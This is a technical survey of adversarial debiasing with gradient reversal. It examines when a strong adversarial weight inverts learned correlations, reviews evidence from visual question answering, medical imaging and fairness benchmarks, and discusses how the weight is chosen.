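Conditional independence would also prevent the negative weight in the example. Among cases with the same s, $x_1$ carries no information about b, so any nonzero weight on b would create a dependence. This is not true in general. *The cost of fairness in classification* finds that a penalty based on equality of opportunity, which compares only the truly positive cases, also changes the threshold, but by multiplying it instead of adding to it.

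Reimers and colleagues say their model doesn't cover every kind of bias. For instance, if an employer predicts absence from work, sex may affect absence through pregnancy both in the training data and after training. A designer can't determine from the data alone whether to cancel such a difference, ignore it or use it.

### Pushing the adversary past chance

An inversion can also arise in a model that should have stopped at independence, because the reversed loss rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong rather than uncertain. If the adversary is reliably wrong, its predictions are still as informative as reliably correct ones.

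If the adversary gives the true label a probability of q, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the score (the logit) of that label is

$$-(1-q).$$

The reversal layer turns this gradient into a push that lowers the score. The push is weak when the adversary is confidently right and grows as the adversary becomes confidently wrong, reaching 0.99 when q, the probability the adversary gives the correct label, is 0.01. The loss has no upper limit.

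Suppose z is a single number, equal to m for every woman and −m for every man, and a fixed adversary's score for "woman" is 2z. The push on z is then 2(1 − q), which is the push on the score multiplied by the adversary's coefficient of 2. The last column gives the push of 2q that results from training the encoder on swapped labels, the variant described in the section on gradient reversal.

| m | Probability of true label, q | Adversary's loss | Push with reversal | Push with swapped labels |
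|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 1.96 | 0.04 |

At m = 0, everyone has the same z, so z contains no information about sex. But the push is still 1.00, and it moves women towards negative values and men towards positive ones. By m = −1, z again predicts sex perfectly, but with the opposite sign.

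A larger λ makes it easier to jump past zero. If training adjusted z directly by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, then at m = 0 and λ = 1 the women's z values would move by 0.01. At λ = 100 they would move by 1, so z would go from carrying no information about sex to a perfect inverted code in a single step, before the adversary could adapt. Adam would shrink this difference because it rescales the steps.

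Swapped labels give a mirror image of the reversal column. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, prefer swapped labels because they push harder early in training. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) replaced the reversal layer for the same reason and reports more stable training in some early experiments. The table suggests that reversal overshoots more, because its push gets stronger past zero.

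Swapped labels can still overshoot, because their push at m = 0 is as strong as that of gradient reversal. Tzeng and colleagues warn that swapping labels causes oscillation when both groups' representations can change, because the adversary can flip the sign of its predictions in response.

### Why the best possible adversary would undo the flip

For any fixed encoder, the best adversary outputs the true probability of each label given z, as Roy and Boddeti (2019) show in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*. Its average loss is then the uncertainty about b that remains once z is known, which is never larger than the uncertainty without z:

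$$\min_{\text{adversary}} L_b = H(b\mid z)\;\le\;H(b).$$

For two groups of equal size, the right-hand side is 0.69 nats. The losses of 2.13 and 4.02 in the table exceed this only because the adversary is out of date. At m = −1, a freshly trained adversary would have a negative coefficient, classify everyone correctly and push m back towards zero. Against such an adversary, the encoder maximises the loss by making z independent of b, so it gains nothing by inverting the correlation.

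Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) reach a similar conclusion in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*. They derive the adversarial loss from the goal of reducing the information that z contains about b. The derivation requires the adversary to be the best possible predictor of b, so some of the error in practice may come from adversaries that predict b less well. They suggest that training the adversary for longer could help.

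This kind of inversion therefore happens only when optimisation is imperfect, as with the lag in the circling example from the section on gradient reversal. It is an error under both kinds of independence, because neither allows the prediction to encode b with its sign reversed.

An adversary with a loss above 0.69 is doing worse than it would by ignoring z. This doesn't prove that z contains b, because an overconfident adversary can have a high loss on pure noise. Accuracy well below 50% is stronger evidence that z contains b.

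With more than two groups, a wrong answer can still reveal b, but less directly. Roy and Boddeti compare two adversaries that each give the true label, one of three, a probability of 0.33. The first adversary gives the other two labels 0.17 and 0.5, while the second splits the remaining probability equally between them. Both have the same loss, but the uneven output is more informative. Roy and Boddeti conclude that when training stops short of equilibrium, minimising the probability of the true label favours the most certain outputs, which can leak the most information.

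Squared error has the same problem when b is a number such as age. If b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an adversary that always predicts 0 has an average error of 1, while one that predicts −b has an average error of 4. The encoder therefore does better by making the adversary predict −b than by removing b. Adeli and colleagues point out that it is even easier to shift all of the adversary's predictions by the same amount, which can make the error arbitrarily large without changing the correlation. The squared correlation avoids both problems because it lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change when the predictions' sign is reversed.

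Outliers may make an overshoot more likely. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, cites earlier work warning that gradient reversal can become unstable when an outlier produces a very large gradient in the adversary. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each score never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a very large gradient at z must come from the adversary's weights, which multiply the gradient as it is backpropagated to z.

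### Does a flip in z reach the prediction?

A flipped code in z doesn't necessarily invert the prediction, because the task head is also being trained to lower the task loss. If b helps to predict y in the training data, the head can learn the new code and keep using b in the original direction. In the skewed X-ray data, z might represent women by negative numbers at first and positive numbers later, while the head still predicted that men were more likely to be sick. The prediction would be inverted only if the task head also lagged behind the encoder, for example because training stopped just after the flip.

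When the adversary receives only the model's output, no later task head can correct the sign, so any overshoot appears directly in the predictions. If the model gives men higher scores and the adversary has learned to associate high scores with men, the reversed gradient lowers men's scores and raises women's. If the adversary then adapts too slowly, women's scores can end up higher than men's.

The task loss opposes this, because it still rewards high scores for the mostly male patients with effusion. But its gradient on each score can't be larger than 1 in magnitude, while the reversed gradient can be as large as λ times the adversary's coefficient. A strong weight can therefore overpower the task loss while the adversary is out of date.

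### Rewarding evidence against the usual answer

A bias-only adversary predicts the task label itself, so its errors are wrong task labels. In question answering, training rewards the question encoder when the adversary predicts the wrong answer from the question alone.

Grand and Belinkov give a figure that shows how strong this incentive can be. In the training data of VQA-CP's first version, the answer to about 90% of the questions that begin "Is there a" is "no". Suppose the adversary sees only that opening and gives "no" a probability of p. Its average loss on these questions is

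$$-0.9\log p-0.1\log(1-p).$$

The adversary's loss is 0.33 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 2.08 at p = 0.1. Moving its prediction from 0.9 to an uninformative 0.5 raises the loss by 0.37, while moving it to 0.1, so that it favours "yes", raises the loss by 1.76. The encoder therefore gains almost five times as much by supplying evidence for the unusual answer as by supplying none.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a separate adversary, which can correct such a flip if it keeps up with the main model. The adversary would soon learn that the encoding it had associated with "yes" usually goes with "no", and the main model could learn the same. An inversion with this design therefore requires the adversary to lag behind, as does an overshoot with an ordinary nuisance label.

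Ramakrishnan and colleagues also add a second term that rewards the question encoder for making the adversary's answers uncertain and the main model's answers certain. Uncertainty is greatest at p = 0.5 and equal at 0.1 and 0.9, so the adversary's part of this term doesn't favor a confident "yes" over a confident "no".

If the penalty applies to the main model's own output, the model can learn the opposite correlation by optimising its objective perfectly. Teney and colleagues built such a model as a deliberately crude baseline, without a separate adversary or a reversal layer. They paired each question with a random picture and trained the model to give the correct answer a low probability, since the picture no longer supported it. But the correct answer is usually the common one, so the model learns to give the common answer a low probability.

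A simplified version has an exact solution. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only answers, that the model can't extract anything useful from the pictures, and that it gives "no" a probability of p on every question. The task loss plus the penalty is

$$-0.9\log p-0.1\log(1-p)+\lambda\left[0.9p+0.1(1-p)\right].$$

The value of p that minimises this depends on λ:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
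| Probability of "no" | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

At λ = 2 the model no longer prefers "no", and at higher weights it prefers "yes". The objective has a single minimum, and at these higher weights the preference is inverted there, so successful training leads to the inversion. Teney and colleagues report results for weights of 5 and 12, but their model can use the pictures and has a different task loss, so the probabilities in the table illustrate the mechanism but don't predict their results.

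Demographic parity can't justify this inversion, since the method has no groups whose rates should be equal. The usual answer is often a sensible starting point. As Ramakrishnan and colleagues say, a model may reasonably default to a blue sky as long as it changes its answer when the picture shows a grey one. A model biased against answering "blue" would do worse on ordinary photographs and have an advantage only on a test set built to make the usual answers rare.

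### Compensation through proxies

A model that must satisfy demographic parity without receiving the protected attribute b has to estimate b from its other inputs. Lipton and colleagues study methods that use b during training but not for predictions. Adversarial debiasing also works this way if b isn't an input. However, Lipton and colleagues' experiments constrain the correlation between b and the prediction instead of using a neural adversary.

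They begin with invented hiring data for 2,000 people. Men have 11 years of work experience on average and women have 5. Past employers looked only at experience, with a 50% chance of hiring someone with 10.2 years and about 99% for someone with 12. Women also have longer hair, which played no part in the decisions. (The published recipe for the data gives longer hair to the more experienced group, so the groups in one of its lines are probably the wrong way round.)

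An ordinary classifier used experience and hired more men. The constrained classifier favoured long hair, which nearly equalised the hiring rates, with the women's rate at about 105% of the men's. Several women with at least 12 years of experience lost their offers because they had short hair, while some less experienced men with long hair gained offers.

The linear example shows why a model would learn the opposite correlation. In this version, the second input is a noisy proxy, b plus independent noise with variance 1, and the penalty grows without limit. The last column gives the error on matched data.

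| Second input | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on second input | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1.000 |
| Noisy proxy | 0.180 | −0.144 | 0.935 |
| b itself | 0.265 | −0.212 | 0.905 |

Without a second input, the model can't cancel the b that comes with $x_1$, so it has to ignore $x_1$ and predict a constant. With the proxy as a second input, it can cancel b. Ordinary training would give the proxy a weight of +0.238, but the penalty makes the weight negative. If b is higher for men and the proxy is short hair, two equally qualified women receive different scores when only one of them has short hair.

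Lipton and colleagues note that this creates a perverse incentive. A designer can improve such a model by adding inputs that reveal the protected attribute but are irrelevant to the job. In the table, adding an irrelevant proxy lowers the error from 1.000 to 0.935.

The researchers found a milder version of the hair problem in about 9,000 real applications to a university's master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. The rest of each application predicted gender only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 59%. The constraint changed 43 decisions on the test data from admission to rejection, including those of five women whose applications resembled men's. Many of those who gained a place were men whose applications resembled women's.

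*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how the model can reach parity by favouring applicants who want to study human-computer interaction, a field that more women have chosen, over those who want to study machine learning. A measure meant to help women would then disadvantage women who apply to work in machine learning, the more male-dominated field.

This can happen even with perfect optimisation, because the harm to short-haired women is part of the best solution available to a model that receives hair length but not sex as input. Such treatment of individuals is hard to defend, but demographic parity permits it because the criterion compares only the groups' overall rates and places no condition on who within each group gets the job.

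Giving the model the protected attribute would avoid the problem. An employer could then set a separate threshold for each group and hire the best-qualified women first, regardless of their hair. In the admissions data, such thresholds brought the women's admission rate close to the men's, and accuracy was less than one percentage point below the constrained model's. The constrained model never got the women's rate above 77.6% of the men's. But the law may forbid different thresholds for men and women, which is a common reason for withholding the attribute.

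How much harm the proxies do depends on how well they reveal b. If the inputs determine b exactly, Lipton and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible model can reconstruct it and behave as though it had received b directly. Networks can read a patient's sex from chest X-rays almost perfectly, so a model trained on X-rays could compensate by sex itself. The scrubbed CVs from the first section revealed gender with only 75% to 80% accuracy, so a model trained on them would often apply the compensation to the wrong person.

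## Have trained models learned inverted correlations?

A model has learned an inverted correlation if it performs better when the correlation between b and y is the reverse of that in the training data. Researchers can check for this by scoring one trained model on three test sets, where the correlation matches the training data, is absent, or is reversed. A model that relies on the training correlation scores highest on the matched set instead of the reversed one. If b doesn't affect the predictions among cases with the same y, all three scores are equal.

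### What the three scores measure

Take the skewed chest X-rays again, with equal numbers of men and women, half of all patients sick, and 95% of patients fitting the pattern. Let a be the accuracy on patients who fit the training pattern (sick men and healthy women) and c the accuracy on those who break it (healthy men and sick women). If a share q of the test patients fits the pattern, the overall accuracy is

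$$qa+(1-q)c.$$

With q = 0.95 for the matched set and q = 0.05 for the reversed set, the matched score minus the reversed score is 0.9(a − c). A positive difference means the model uses sex in the original direction, and a negative one means it uses sex in the opposite direction. If women's X-rays are harder to read in general, the comparison still holds, because a and c each include one group of women. Difficulty distorts it only if it affects, say, sick women more than healthy women.

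A negative difference isn't always an error. The best classifier with demographic parity on these data, which flagged half of each sex, would score 55% on the matched set, 76% on the uncorrelated set and 98% on the reversed set if its error rates for each kind of patient stayed the same. It treats being a woman as evidence of disease because demographic parity requires it to here. A collapsed model that calls everyone healthy scores 50% on all three sets, so equal scores don't always mean success.

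In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) trained a classifier to predict from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the nuisance label. They selected users so that the correlation between gender and city took many values in the training and test data, including values of opposite sign. They changed no labels and kept the share of each city and each gender fixed, so only the correlation could affect the score.

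Their method gives the classifier gender as an extra input during training and uses no adversary. For a new user, the classifier averages its predictions for the two genders, weighted by how common each gender is. On a test set with a much weaker correlation than the training set, this raised F1 (a score that combines false alarms and misses) from 0.79 to 0.85.

Landeiro and Culotta measured robustness by the standard deviation of F1 across all the shifts between training and test. It was 0.028 with correct gender labels and 0.062 when 20% of the labels were wrong. But a standard deviation can't reveal an inversion, because it is the same whether F1 falls or rises as the test correlation moves away from the training correlation. Plotting the score against the test correlation shows the direction. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) does this for several methods,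 including some that penalise dependence without an adversary.

The best evidence that λ causes inversion would be models trained with gradient reversal that differ only in λ, each scored on all three sets. The models' advantage on matched data would shrink to zero as λ rose, then become a disadvantage. Experiments on question answering come closest, though none has all of these features.

### Question answering when the usual answers change

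VQA-CP, the benchmark for questions about pictures, provides a reversed test set. The benchmark has two versions, and the second comes from a later dataset with weaker biases.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with their bias-only adversary and an extra term that rewards uncertainty in the adversary's answers. On version 1, this raised yes/no accuracy on the reversed test set from 35.3% to 74.2%. The adversary alone raised it only to 35.7%, although the overall accuracy reported for that setting doesn't match the scores for the separate answer types. On version 2, the adversary alone raised yes/no accuracy from 38.4% to 54.5%.

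These gains are weak evidence of an inversion, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't report how the same trained networks score on test data that match the training data. They measured the loss of accuracy on ordinary data by retraining on the original datasets, which produces a different model. Without the uncertainty term, accuracy on the reversed set began to fall at a λ of about 0.2 and was much lower by 0.35. An inversion alone would have raised that accuracy, so the fall suggests that the question encoder was losing useful information, which is also their explanation.

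Grand and Belinkov set aside a random 10% of the training data to score the same network on matched and reversed questions. In this table, "other" covers all answers except yes, no and numbers, and all scores are percentages.

| | Yes/no, matched | Yes/no, reversed | Matched minus reversed | Other, matched | Other, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, ordinary training | 86.98 | 42.58 | +44.40 | 56.41 | 42.71 |
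| Version 1, gradient reversal | 65.32 | 77.64 | −12.32 | 37.22 | 26.97 |
| Version 1, with schedule | 67.28 | 75.01 | −7.73 | 35.71 | 25.67 |
| Version 2, ordinary training | 84.76 | 41.70 | +43.06 | 57.04 | 44.59 |
| Version 2, gradient reversal | 67.39 | 59.33 | +8.06 | 38.37 | 30.41 |
| Version 2, with schedule | 69.23 | 59.74 | +9.49 | 49.36 | 40.76 |

On version 1, gradient reversal flips the order of the two yes/no scores, which suggests that the network learned to prefer the unusual answer. On version 2, the network still does better on matched questions. The scores for other answers fall on both sets in both versions, so for those answers the adversary removed useful information without causing an inversion.

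The formula for the X-rays gives a rough estimate of the size of the flip. Suppose the usual answer is correct for 90% of the matched yes/no questions and 10% of the reversed ones. The ordinary network would then be right 93% of the time when the usual answer is correct and 37% of the time when it isn't. With gradient reversal, these figures would be 64% and 79%. The 90% comes from questions that begin "Is there a", so the true figures for all yes/no questions may differ.

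Results for separate types of question on the reversed set of version 1 support this reading:

| Question begins | Questions | Ordinary training | Gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a | 6,501 | 16.75 | 93.41 |
| Is this a | 7,177 | 29.70 | 86.27 |
| Does the | 3,525 | 24.02 | 94.34 |
| Is there | 5,265 | 68.83 | 78.45 |
| Is this | 13,063 | 76.96 | 64.85 |

On the matched yes/no questions, the ordinary network could use both the picture and a helpful bias, and it reached 87%. The adversarially trained network is unlikely to have reached 93% on "Is there a" questions from the pictures alone. A preference for "yes" would explain the score, because the usual answer in training was "no" and the test set roughly reverses the answer frequencies.

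The results on "Is this" questions are also consistent with inverted correlations. The ordinary network did well on these questions, so their usual answers had probably changed little between training and test, and a network with inverted preferences should do worse. The adversarially trained network did do worse, but a general loss of information would have had the same effect.

The flip could also be due to the mix of questions, which differs between the reversed set and the held-out training data. The reversed set's yes/no questions may be easier for an unbiased network. Scores for each question type on both sets would help settle this, but Grand and Belinkov don't report them. They also selected their settings on the reversed set, which favours a network with an inverted preference.

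Grand and Belinkov interpret the 77.64% as a sign that the network learned, to some degree, to answer yes/no questions without relying on the usual answers, since it is well above chance. They worry that "the pendulum has swung too far", but by this they mean that the network ignores useful parts of the question. For example, it answered "beach" when asked which animal was in a picture, and it had trouble with a question that required knowing that mustard is yellow.

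### Did a stronger weight cause the flip?

The adversary probably caused the flip, because the ordinary network had no such preference. Whether the size of the weight mattered is less clear, since the order flipped on version 1, where the encoder's weight was 0.001, but not on version 2, where it was 0.005. The stronger bias in version 1 seems to explain the difference better, because it increases the encoder's reward for making the adversary favour the unusual answer.

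Grand and Belinkov swept both the loss weight and the reversal factor, but they plotted only overall accuracy on the reversed set. On version 1, many combinations beat ordinary training. Large loss weights worked better with small reversal factors, and vice versa. No network beat ordinary training with a loss weight of 0.001, and many runs with weights above 1 failed because the gradients grew without limit.

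Across the runs on version 1, networks that scored higher on the reversed set tended to score lower on the matched set. The paper reports r² = −0.355, but a square can't be negative, so the figure is presumably r, which would make the correlation modest. On version 2, there was no significant correlation.

The schedule that delays the reversal and then phases it in had little to do with the preference for unusual answers. On version 2, it raised overall accuracy on the reversed set from 36.33% to 42.33%. Yes/no accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, while accuracy on other questions rose by more than 10, so the schedule seems mainly to have preserved useful information. On version 1, every run with a schedule did worse than the run with the same weights and no schedule, and many runs diverged. Grand and Belinkov suggest that a delay gives the network time to overfit when the bias is strong.

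This is suggestive evidence that gradient reversal can produce an inverted correlation in a trained network, but it provides little evidence about whether a larger λ makes one more likely.

### A penalty that inverts the answers

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* interprets VQA-CP scores less favorably. Its inverted random guesser does so well on version 2 without using the images that a score above 50% on the reversed set is no evidence that a network uses them. The same is presumably true of version 1, where the biases are stronger.

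Teney and colleagues tested several crude methods on matched questions as well. The table gives yes/no accuracy on version 2 as percentages.

| | Matched | Reversed | Matched minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing by training frequency | 70.10 | 25.87 | +44.23 |
| Guessing by inverted frequency | 55.36 | 83.25 | −27.89 |
| Ordinary network | 79.45 | 42.98 | +36.47 |
| Same network, top answer forbidden | 44.12 | 82.44 | −38.32 |
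| Random-picture penalty, λ = 5 | 70.66 | 75.06 | −4.40 |
| Random-picture penalty, λ = 12 | 64.22 | 83.89 | −19.67 |

(The 55.36% is surprisingly high. With only two possible answers, the two kinds of guessing should add up to 100% on any one set, and on the matched set they add up to 125%. Perhaps some types of question had only one of the two answers in the training data, which leaves nothing to invert.)

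In the fourth row, the network never gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. This ruins its accuracy on matched data but nearly doubles it on the reversed set. Nobody would use such a network, yet its yes/no score on the reversed set would beat those of the gradient-reversal networks from Ramakrishnan and colleagues and from Grand and Belinkov.

The last two rows come from the penalty on random pictures described in the previous section, and they are the clearest evidence that raising a weight can invert a trained network's preferences. On yes/no questions, the matched score minus the reversed score falls from +36 points with ordinary training to −4 at λ = 5 and −20 at λ = 12. On questions about numbers, the reversed score passes the matched score only at λ = 12, by 41.60% to 34.40%. On other questions, the matched score stays above the reversed score at both weights.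 The reversed score for these questions rises from 43.95% to 45.99% at λ = 5, then falls to 44.20% at λ = 12, so a moderate weight may bring a small real benefit.

However, this penalty uses no gradient reversal and no separate adversary that could correct a flipped correlation, so the same weights may have a different effect with gradient reversal.

Belinkov and colleagues' experiment with swapped premises combined a similar idea with gradient reversal. With 40% of the premises swapped, the network labelled only about 5% of the hypotheses containing "empty" as contradictions. In fact, 93% of them were contradictions, compared with about a third of all hypotheses. This also looks like an inversion, but the evidence comes from a small number of sentences and doesn't include results on a reversed test set.

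Teney and colleagues also show why retraining on the original dataset hides the problem. After retraining, the network with λ = 12 scored 76.53% on yes/no questions, about one point below the ordinary network. On matched questions from VQA-CP, the same penalty lowered the score by 15 points. The original dataset pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are nearly balanced and there is little correlation to invert. The small losses that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report after retraining on that dataset therefore don't rule out an inversion in the networks they trained on VQA-CP.

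### Medical images: too little correction

Experiments on medical images point the other way. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ten training methods on three tasks:

- **Digits:** telling 0–4 from 5–9, with thin or thick handwriting as the nuisance label.
- **Chest X-rays:** detecting pleural effusion in CheXpert images, with the patient's sex as the nuisance label.
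- **Eye scans:** detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the nuisance label.

In each training set, 95% of the images followed the link between the task label and the nuisance label, and both labels were split evenly. This correlation is extreme, but Müller and Berens point to a COVID-19 dataset in which almost all positive X-rays came from one source. They trained each method five times on different parts of the data. The table gives average AUROC for the task on uncorrelated and reversed test sets. "Balanced" means that the rarer combinations of labels appeared more often during training.

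| | Digits, uncorr. | Digits, reversed | X-rays, uncorr. | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, uncorr. | Eye scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 | 88 | 79 | 46 | 92 | 74 |
| Balanced | 97 | 97 | 88 | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| Gradient reversal | 97 | 96 | 83 | 64 | 97 | 93 |
| Gradient reversal, balanced | 97 | 96 | 85 | 72 | 97 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 96 | 92 | 79 | 49 | 95 | 88 |
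| Distance correlation, balanced | 98 | 98 | 88 | 85 | 99 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 96 | 98 | 88 | 85 | 97 | 97 |
| Mutual information, balanced | 96 | 97 | 86 | 84 | 98 | 97 |
| Mean discrepancy | 96 | 91 | 74 | 49 | 94 | 82 |
| Mean discrepancy, balanced | 97 | 97 | 82 | 77 | 97 | 93 |

The last six methods split z into one part for the task and one for the nuisance label, and penalise a measure of the dependence between them. Mutual information is the slowest of these measures to train with, because a second network has to estimate it. On the X-rays, training took 52 minutes to converge with mutual information, 19 with gradient reversal, and 3 with distance correlation on balanced data.

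Gradient reversal never does better on the reversed set than on the uncorrelated one. The difference in AUROC that remains between the two sets is only 1 point on the digits and 4 on the eye scans. On the X-rays, gradient reversal narrows the difference from 33 points to 19, so the network still uses sex in the original direction. A probe confirms that z still contains sex, though it can't show the direction of any use. It classified each X-ray by the sex of the 30 patients with the most similar z, and it was right 69% of the time after gradient reversal and 85% after ordinary training.

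Only the mutual information method on the digits scored higher on reversed data than on uncorrelated data, by one or two points. Scores varied about as much between the five training runs, so the gap is not evidence of an inversion.

Müller and Berens also tested the networks on the standard test set of each collection, but these sets don't reproduce the 95% correlation. The earlier benchmark by Müller and colleagues included a matched test set. With gradient reversal, its X-ray results, given in the first section, fall steadily from matched to uncorrelated to reversed data. Accuracy on the digits falls in the same order, from 97.6% to 92.5% to 89.7%.

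These results are good evidence that gradient reversal doesn't generally lead to inversion, even with a very strong correlation in the training data. They are much weaker evidence about large weights, because neither benchmark reports how the scores change with λ. Both kept the network with the lowest loss on held-out data that had the same 95% correlation, which probably favoured networks that still used the nuisance label.

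Müller and Berens varied the strength of the correlation in the training data, up to 98%. On the X-rays, gradient reversal without balancing helped less once the correlation passed 90%, whereas on VQA-CP the more biased version produced the flip. This may be because the adversary predicts sex for the X-rays but the answer itself for VQA-CP, where an encoder that misleads the adversary directly supplies evidence for a different answer.

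### Closing one gap can reverse another

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) report that a fairness measure changed sign in their study of the Adult income data. The study does not use gradient reversal or a second network. Their "adversarial training" means training on inputs altered to fool the model. The objective also limits the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities, with a penalty that grows for as long as the model exceeds the limit.

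Rivas and Frank tried five limits with two models, logistic regression and a small neural network. The table shows the loosest and tightest limits under the strongest attack on the inputs. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means a higher rate for men. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

| | Limit | Gap in share flagged | Gap in true positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
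|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.025 | +15.37 | +9.76 | 70.67% |
| Logistic regression | 0.005 | +0.25 | −19.87 | 58.98% |
| Neural network | 0.025 | +14.81 | +1.75 | 73.07% |
| Neural network | 0.005 | +2.91 | −22.50 | 66.95% |

With the tight limit, the models flag men and women at nearly equal rates, as intended. But they now recognise high-earning women much more often than high-earning men. A formula in the paper helps to explain why. Write t and f for the rates of flags among high earners and everyone else, π for the share of high earners, and m and w for men and women. The gap in the share flagged is

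$$\pi_m(t_m-t_w)+(1-\pi_m)(f_m-f_w)+(\pi_m-\pi_w)(t_w-f_w).$$

On the Adult data, $\pi_m$ exceeds $\pi_w$ by about 0.20, so the last term is positive for any model that flags high-earning women more often than other women. For the total to be zero, at least one other term must be negative, which means men must have a lower true positive rate than women, a lower false positive rate, or both.

The reversal can also begin long before the model flags men and women at equal rates. On unaltered inputs with a limit of 0.015, logistic regression still flagged men 9.1 points more often than women, but its true positive rate was already 3.0 points higher for women. Compared with the same training without a limit, the share of men flagged fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women flagged rose by only 1.0 point.

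Rivas and Frank trained three times at each setting. The point at which the gap reverses is uncertain because the variation between runs was larger than the average gap near that point. The gap changed sign in 18 of the 24 series. Each series covers one model, one training seed and one attack strength across the five limits.

This is direct evidence that tightening a parity penalty can reverse a conditional gap, and gradient reversal for demographic parity has the same target. In the table, the share of men flagged never fell below the share of women flagged on average, so the result isn't evidence that a penalty overshoots that target. The paper also doesn't include a comparison with a fixed weight, so it can't show how the reversal would depend on λ.

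### Signed measurements in other fields

Clear reports of an inversion caused by gradient reversal are hard to find for skin lesions, coloured digits, speech or clinical records. Some of the measures in use couldn't detect one, such as the spuriousness score of Kumar and colleagues, which doesn't account for the sign of a correlation. In the skin-lesion segmentation study described earlier, gradient reversal only partly closed the gap between lighter and darker skin. The warning about speech synthesis concerned unstable training rather than inversion.

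In clinical data, researchers often can't build a reversed test set without discarding most patients. Brown and colleagues instead propose varying how strongly a model's representation encodes the sensitive attribute, from not at all to very strongly, and checking whether the fairness measures change with it. With a signed fairness measure, this test could also show an inversion if the gap passes through zero as the encoding weakens, although in medicine the correct gap isn't always zero.

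Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, do use a signed measure of bias. They studied how roads affect forest cover, which a model estimates from satellite images. If the model's errors are related to roads, the estimated effect of roads will be wrong. The measure is the slope from a regression of the model's error on the presence of a road, so an overcorrection would change the slope's sign.

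Sanford and colleagues ran a simulation with real images from West Africa in which roads had no true effect on forest cover. They made some places look greener than they were, as steep slopes can look from above, and put fewer roads there. With ordinary predictions, roads appeared to reduce forest cover. An overcorrected model would have made roads appear to increase it. They report that predictions from adversarial training recover the true effect of zero, which is evidence against an inversion at the weight they chose.

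Sanford and colleagues' adversary penalises a link between roads and the model's errors, whereas demographic parity would penalise a link between roads and its predictions. If roads really did reduce forest cover, correct predictions could reflect that without being penalised. Training therefore puts less pressure on the model to cancel a true relationship. Sanford and colleagues do warn about setting the weight too high, but the danger they describe is noise. A model that determined forest cover by tossing a coin would satisfy their constraint, but its predictions would be useless.

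## How is the adversarial weight chosen?

Most researchers choose λ by training a model at several values and comparing the results on held-out data. They need a rule for weighing accuracy against independence, and a different rule or different data can change the chosen λ by a factor of ten or more. Users can also skip the comparison and keep their software's default.

### Software defaults

AIF360 and Fairlearn are open-source fairness toolkits that implement Zhang and colleagues' method, in which the adversary receives the model's output. AIF360 defaults to a weight of 0.1 and 50 epochs of training. Setting its weight to "None" gives Zhang and colleagues' growing weight of $\sqrt{t}$. Fairlearn defaults to a weight of 1.0 and one epoch. A third toolkit, described in Critical Data's *Adversarial Debiasing (M04) API*, uses a gradient reversal layer and a default weight of 0.5.

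A default weight needs no validation data, but the same value can be a strong penalty in one program and a weak one in another. *Adversarial domain adaptation to reduce sample bias* (2020) reports an extreme example from particle physics. A classifier trained on one sample of events (the source) had an AUROC of 0.657 on another (the target) without an adversary. One training set-up raised this to 0.756 with λ = 20, and another raised it to 0.760 with λ = 0.00001, a weight two million times smaller.

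### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. As with the skewed X-rays, 95% of the training patients fit the pattern (sick men and healthy women). Someone trains five models at each λ, each from different random starting weights, and averages the results. The signed gap is the percentage of men flagged minus the percentage of women flagged, in percentage points, on data where sex and disease are unrelated. A probe predicts sex from z on the same data, where chance accuracy is 50%. The seed spread is the standard deviation of the signed gap across the five runs.

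| λ | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, uncorrelated | Accuracy, reversed | Signed gap | Probe | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 72% | 49.5% | +50 | 88% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 94.3% | 79% | 63.7% | +34 | 81% | 3 |
| 1 | 91.1% | 83% | 74.9% | +18 | 70% | 6 |
| 3 | 76.6% | 82% | 87.4% | −12 | 64% | 14 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

At λ = 10 the model has collapsed and calls everyone healthy. Between them, some common selection rules lead to all five values:

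| Rule | Chosen λ |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on matched data | 0 |
| Largest λ within 1 point of the best matched accuracy | 0.3 |
| Largest λ within 5 points of the best matched accuracy | 1 |
| Highest accuracy on uncorrelated data | 1 |
| Smallest λ with an absolute gap of at most 15 points | 3 |
| Smallest λ with a probe accuracy of at most 65% | 3 |
| Highest accuracy on reversed data | 3 |
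| Smallest absolute gap | 10 |

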